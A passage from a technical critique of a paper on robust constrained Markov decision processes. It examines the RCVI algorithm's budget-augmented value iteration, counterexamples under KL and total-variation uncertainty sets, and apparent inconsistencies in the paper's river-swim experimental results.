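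The strict comparison is sometimes a good one, as in the three-step example with a KL ball, where the policy with memory reaches the threshold on every path and is optimal. A KL ball excludes transitions that are impossible in the simulator, but any possible sequence of bad outcomes still gets full weight, however unlikely.

Total variation balls are much worse in this respect. A ball of any positive radius allows some chance of moving to any state at every step. A policy must therefore reach the threshold even if it keeps landing in the state that offers the least utility. For utilities that do not change over time, such a policy exists only if

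$$b\le\max_a c(s_1,a)+(H-1)\min_s\max_a c(s,a).$$

Suppose the utility is 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones, as in an introductory example in the paper. If any state is unsafe, the second term is zero and the threshold can be at most 1, however long the episode is. The theorem then does not cover a robot that has to be safe for an average of nine steps out of ten. It also does not cover the three-step example, where the right-hand side is 0 and the threshold is 1.

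Even when a strict policy exists, it can earn far less than the best policy. Ganguly and Ghosh give a two-step example with a known model and a threshold of 1/2. A risky action leads to A or B with equal probability, and a safe action leads to C. B pays nothing. The table shows their example, their variant without the safe action, and a new variant, with exact values and $\kappa=0$:

| Example | Choices at A | Utility at C | Best policy on average | RCVI | Strict policy |
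|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Utility 1 and reward 1, or less of both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| No safe action | Utility 1 and reward 0, or utility 1/2 and reward 1 | – | 0 | Misses the threshold by 1/4 | None exists |
| New variant | Utility 1 and reward 0.9, or utility 1/2 and reward 1 | 1/2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

In the original example, the strict rule forbids the risky action because it might lead to B, so the resulting policy earns 0. The linear program lets the surplus at A offset the shortfall at B, so its policy takes the risky action and earns 1/2. If A's probability could fall to 0.25, the linear program's policy would mix the two actions and earn 1/6.

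In the second example, a feasible policy exists, but it has to collect a utility of 1 at A to make up for B. RCVI chooses its action at A using only the budget there, which is 1/2. It picks the action with utility 1/2 and the higher reward, which leaves none of the surplus utility needed at the first step, so the resulting policy violates the constraint. The third example restores a safe action with just enough utility. RCVI makes the same choice at A, which makes the risky action infeasible, so it earns no reward, although 0.45 is possible. The theorem still holds because the strict policies also earn no reward.

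The constraint guarantee requires weaker assumptions than the reward guarantee. If the linear program at the starting state has a solution, the computed utility is at least $b-\kappa$. The error bound for the returned policy holds whether or not a strict policy exists. If none exists, a team can therefore still certify the constraint and compute the robust reward accurately, but it can't tell how much more another policy would earn.

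### What the experiments show

Ganguly and Ghosh compared RCVI with four memoryless methods: RNPG, RRPO, EpiRC-PGS and a robust version of CRPO. They used KL uncertainty sets on a river-swim task with six states and on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. In the tests, they perturbed the transitions at random and averaged 100 episodes:

| Method | River swim: reward | River swim: cost (limit 4.5) | Random problem: reward | Random problem: cost (limit 15) |
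|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCVI | 5.50 | 4.41 | 21.01 | 14.96 |
| RNPG | 6.05 | 8.23 | 22.95 | 23.55 |
| RRPO | 5.00 | 6.00 | 20.15 | 19.85 |
| EpiRC-PGS | 14.11 | 9.21 | 20.54 | 22.77 |
| Robust CRPO | 12.78 | 11.55 | 31.15 | 24.12 |

Only RCVI met both limits. Ganguly and Ghosh chose the limits so that the other methods would find no feasible policy, and they attribute these failures to the lack of memory. But memory is never needed just to satisfy a single constraint when the set is rectangular, so the failures must have another cause, such as searches that had not converged, policies that ignored the step number, or differences in evaluation.

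With looser limits (7 and 30 for river swim, 25 and 50 for the random problem), all the methods met the constraint and earned similar rewards. RCVI converged in the fewest iterations, though its iterations involve different work from the other methods'. These runs don't show the gain in reward that the three-step example suggests.

The river-swim figures also conflict with the environment's listed rewards and costs. Every unit of reward comes with at least 0.8 units of cost, so EpiRC-PGS could not have earned 14.11 at a cost of 9.21. The stated horizon of 1,000 steps does not fit the cost limit of 4.5 either. Always swimming left gives the lowest long-run cost, about 0.0245 per step in the simulator, or roughly 24 over the episode. The limit is plausible for 100 steps, the number given in the tables of test results.

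The theorem also does not apply to these river-swim runs. A swimmer can drift to the last island and stay there at a cost of 0.9 per step, and six such steps exceed the limit of 4.5. No policy can keep every path within the limit, so the comparison class is empty. RCVI also used only 10 budget levels in river swim, whereas the theory would require about 12 million for 1,000 steps and $\epsilon=0.5$.

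### A grid over one number

With a budget grid, RCVI can search an infinite policy class without reducing it to a finite list. With 20 states, four actions, ten steps and 1,320 budget levels, a randomised policy has 792,000 free probabilities. A grid of policies was already impossible for the ten-state arm, which had only 30. RCVI discretises only the budget, which summarises the history in one number, and optimises exactly over all action probabilities at each augmented state.

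The same idea works for learning in a single unknown model. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds the accumulated constraint violation to the state, using a grid with spacing $1/\sqrt T$ for a run of $T$ steps. The violation follows a known rule, so the algorithm only has to estimate the original transitions. Instead of solving a linear program at each state, it uses a penalty that steepens as violations accumulate, up to a fixed slope. The lost reward and the total violation both grow like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

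For a robust constraint on expected utility, it would be better for the policy to record a target instead, namely the expected utility it must collect from the current state onwards. In the example without a safe action, the first step could then assign A a target of 1 and B a target of 0. In the example with two routes to the same final state, the target in that state would be 1/2 after A and 0 after B. Against a dynamic adversary and a rectangular set, the best reward for each state and target obeys an exact backward recursion, because the worst cases for reward and utility separate at every step. However, the program would have to choose the targets for all possible next states together, which is a larger problem than a linear program with one constraint.
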